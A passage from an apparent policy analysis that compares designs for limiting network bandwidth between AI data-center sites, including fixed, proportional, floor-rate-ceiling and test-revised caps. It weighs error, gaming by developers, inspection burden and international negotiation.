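| Typical error, proportional | 25 Gb/s | 74 Gb/s | 65 Gb/s |
| Best weight η | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Typical error, best combination | 24 Gb/s | 73 Gb/s | 59 Gb/s |

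### Hardware growth and training methods

Uncertainty about hardware favors indexing if the ideal limit rises with the size of a site. It does for lawful traffic, but for training traffic it depends on the regulator's aim. A regulator who wants prohibited runs to take ten times as long, whatever their size, has to allow more bandwidth as larger sites make larger runs possible. A regulator who wants to keep every run below some absolute speed has no reason to allow more training traffic when sites grow, so a fixed limit is close to ideal. Negotiators would have to agree on the aim before they argued about the form of the cap.

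Uncertainty about training methods lowers the correlation, but that doesn't necessarily make a fixed limit better. In the table's middle case, the regulator is also unsure how much communication training will need, for reasons unrelated to the size of sites. The correlation halves, but the ideal limit varies twice as much, so the threshold also halves and the proportional limit is still better. Indexing removes as much squared error as before, but the total is four times as large, so the typical error falls by only 8%.

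The result reverses when better methods tend to come with more compute, as in the last case. This could happen if the companies with the largest sites are also the best at training with little communication. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is weak evidence for the same pattern. The ideal limit would then rise with lawful traffic and fall with better methods, so site size would be a poor predictor of it.

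For pollution, economists can estimate these correlations from decades of data. Sue Wing and colleagues used past emissions, GDP and forecasts to work out which form would have served each country better. Intensity caps did better for a broad range of targets, clearly in developing countries and less clearly in developed ones. Nobody has a comparable record for link caps, so any value of ρ for them is a guess.

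### Unequal losses

Squared error in gigabits per second is a poor measure of harm when the ideal limit could change a hundredfold. A cap of 100 Gb/s is off by 99 Gb/s whether the ideal limit is 1 Gb/s or 199 Gb/s, but it is a hundred times too loose in the first case and about half what it should be in the second. Measuring errors as ratios, by taking logarithms, avoids this problem. By this measure, a proportional limit beats a fixed one if the ideal limit tends to grow as x^a with a greater than one half. Lawful inference traffic meets this condition, with an exponent of about 1. Training traffic also meets it, with an exponent of about 0.75, if sites grow along with the runs and the regulator wants a constant slowdown.

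Measuring errors as ratios still treats a cap at twice the ideal limit as no worse than a cap at half of it. But if a loose cap lets a developer finish a prohibited model, tightening the cap later does not undo that, whereas a regulator can usually fix a tight cap with an exemption. A cautious regulator would therefore aim below the average ideal limit. In the table's first case, assuming errors follow a bell curve, keeping the chance of an overly loose cap to 10% requires a fixed limit of about 49 Gb/s, which is 51 Gb/s below the average ideal. A proportional limit would have to be cut to about 0.69 Mb/s per H100-equivalent, which lowers the average site's limit by only 31 Gb/s. A good index is therefore more useful to a cautious regulator, because it leaves lawful users more bandwidth at the same risk.

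Weitzman's analysis gives some support to the opposite choice, a fixed limit. He thought planners would often prefer to fix quantities because this is better for avoiding very bad mistakes. He was comparing quantities with prices, so his argument applies here only by analogy, but a proportional limit resembles a price in that the total depends on what producers decide to do. If a little too much bandwidth would make a prohibited run practical, a fixed limit is attractive because no operator can raise it.

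### When developers can change the index

The derivation takes x as given, but a developer chooses how many chips to put at a site. Some economists object to intensity caps for this reason, since a limit per unit of output rewards firms for producing more. Sue Wing and colleagues answer that the objection applies only when the limit is on individual producers, because no single firm decides a country's GDP. A link cap applies to individual sites, so the objection holds here.

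Japan's fuel-economy rules set weaker targets for heavier cars, in steps. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) looked for car models bunched at particular weights and found that vehicle weight had increased in response to the rules. They describe the distortions as large. A link cap with size classes, such as one allowance below 50,000 H100-equivalents and a higher one above, would give developers the same reason to build just past each step. A smooth formula has no such steps, although it still rewards every added chip with a larger allowance.

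Accelerators cost too much for anyone to buy them just for the bandwidth, but a developer planning a prohibited run might move chips it already owns to the sites that need better links. Computing power would then be highest where the regulator least wants to allow more traffic, and a correlation estimated before the rule took effect would no longer hold.

### A floor, a rate and a ceiling

The mixed form with a floor is partial indexing under another name. In the weighted formula, the floor is (1 − η) times the average ideal limit, or 20 Gb/s in the first invented case and 70 Gb/s in the last. Adding a ceiling limits what a developer can gain by enlarging a site. With x in H100-equivalents and W in gigabits per second, one version is

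W = 10 + 0.0009 × x, but never more than 200.

A small site of 1,000 H100-equivalents gets 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 Gb/s. A medium site of 100,000 gets 10 + 90 = 100 Gb/s. A very large site of a million would get 10 + 900 = 910 Gb/s, but the ceiling limits it to 200 Gb/s. The ceiling takes effect at about 211,000 H100-equivalents.

The table compares this version with other designs that also give the medium site 100 Gb/s. Figures are total traffic per site in gigabits per second, and the last column is the combined allowance if the owner registers the medium site as ten equal sites.

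| Design | Small | Medium | Very large | Medium, as ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proportional limit | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rate with ceiling | 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Floor plus rate | 10.9 | 100 | 910 | 190 |
| Floor, rate and ceiling | 10.9 | 100 | 200 | 190 |
| Rising as x^0.75 | 3.2 | 100 | 562 | 178 |

The floor matters most to the small site. Loading Lucid Computing's 6-terabyte model takes about 13 hours at 1 Gb/s and 73 minutes at 10.9 Gb/s. The floor also brings back the incentive to register one site as several.

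A per-site compute cap already limits x, but a ceiling keeps the allowance from rising if a government later raises that cap. A ceiling that is too low can obstruct lawful work. Lucid estimates that a site of a million H100-equivalents serving only text would need about 240 Gb/s, more than a ceiling of 200 Gb/s would allow. The site's owner could also escape the ceiling by registering the site as ten smaller ones, which together would get 1,000 Gb/s under a plain rate with a ceiling.

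A cap that rises as x^0.75 matches the growth in what training requires, so the slowdown stays the same if sites and runs grow together. Like the other forms, it tightens if developers add sites of the old size instead. The exact exponent matters little. For a tenfold increase in size, the earlier range of 0.67 to 0.83 changes the cap by about 20% either way, far less than one new training method could change the requirement.

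### Revising the number

None of these formulas adjusts for better training methods. A regulator could change the numbers over time, either on a schedule fixed in advance or in response to tests.

A schedule ties the cap to the date. Developers can't manipulate the date and any inspector can check it, but it is a poor guide to the ideal cap. If training methods didn't improve, a regulator aiming for a constant slowdown would have to raise the cap about 3.3-fold a year to keep up with the growth of frontier runs. If methods cut communication 3.3-fold a year, the cap should stay the same, and if they cut it tenfold a year, the cap should fall by two thirds every year. Whoever writes the schedule has to forecast how fast methods will cut communication.

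Tests could replace the forecast with a measurement. An evaluator would train a mid-sized model with the best available methods over deliberately slow links and find out how little data the sites can exchange before the model gets noticeably worse. If the methods need S times less data than ordinary training, and the regulator wants runs to take s times as long, the cap is

W = (bandwidth for ordinary training) / (s × S).

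In the 10-gigawatt example with full overlap, a site that exchanges gradients with its two neighbors at every step needs 480 Tb/s in each direction. With a target slowdown of tenfold and a measured saving of a hundredfold, its cap would be 480 Gb/s. Lucid also estimates that serving text at an average site in that example takes about 97 Gb/s. If the saving exceeded about 500-fold, the cap would have to be lower than that, and no limit on total traffic could slow the run tenfold without also restricting text services. The saving reported for Streaming DiLoCo is already 400-fold, though on a model with only 1 billion parameters.

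Under the earlier condition, a test counts as an index that tracks the main source of error. If its results correlated at 0.9 with the ideal limit, using them optimally would cut the typical error in the middle case of the invented table from 80 Gb/s to 35 Gb/s. The best combination based on site size reduces it only to 73 Gb/s.

That correlation may be too optimistic. The largest model trained so far with heavy compression had 72 billion parameters, so evaluators would have to extrapolate to frontier scale. They could test only the methods they knew about, and a developer that found a better one would have a reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would lower the developer's own cap. The regulator could assume that unpublished methods are, say, ten times better than published ones, but in this example that would lower the cap to 48 Gb/s, which is too low for text.

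Revising a cap also exposes it to politics. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, found that a government can reach the best outcome in every period by repeatedly updating a quantity limit, provided firms can trade their allowances over time. This advantage can disappear if political "noise" drives some of the updates. The favorable result does not fit link caps well, because operators would have to be allowed to save unused bandwidth for later years, and a developer could save it for a prohibited run. Political noise is still a concern for link caps, as the fate of the Commerce Department's 300-gigabit proposal suggests. A rule could reduce this risk by fixing the formula and the test in advance, so that a new test result would change the cap automatically unless the parties agreed to block the change.

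### What each design asks of inspectors and negotiators

| Design | Inspectors have to establish | Negotiators have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | That a site's equipment cannot exceed one data rate | One number and the definition of a site |
| Proportional limit | The data rate and the chips in service at every site | A rate and a score for each kind of chip |
| Floor, rate and ceiling | The data rate everywhere, and chips at sites between the floor and the ceiling | Three numbers, chip scores and the definition of a site |
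| Rising as x^0.75 | The data rate and the chips in service at every site | A rate, an exponent, chip scores and the definition of a site |
| Scheduled revision | That operators have changed their equipment by each date | The number for every future year |
| Test-based revision | The same, after each test | The test, who runs it and the formula |

Weitzman noted that checking whether a producer passes a standard can be much cheaper than measuring output on a continuous scale. A fixed limit needs only a pass-or-fail check, and the floor and ceiling in the mixed form make such a check enough for many sites. Inspectors would not have to count chips at a small site whose owner accepted the floor as its limit. At a campus that plainly exceeded 211,000 H100-equivalents, they would not need an exact count for the link cap, though the compute cap might still require one.

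Negotiators will find it hard to agree on a number when they can't predict how much it will restrict their countries later. Ellerman and Sue Wing point out that an absolute emissions cap shifts more of the common effort onto whichever country grows faster than expected, and that an agreement may break down if its members don't accept this. They suggest that indexing the cap could make countries more willing to commit for longer than one period. A fixed link cap would likewise restrict the country whose sites grew fastest the most. A proportional limit would spare the United States and China from predicting their own growth, but it would give more bandwidth to the one with more chips. The two countries might well disagree about which kind of limit is fairer.

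Test-based revision is also difficult because the tests are most accurate if each country shows the evaluators its best methods, which are the ones it would least want the other country to see.
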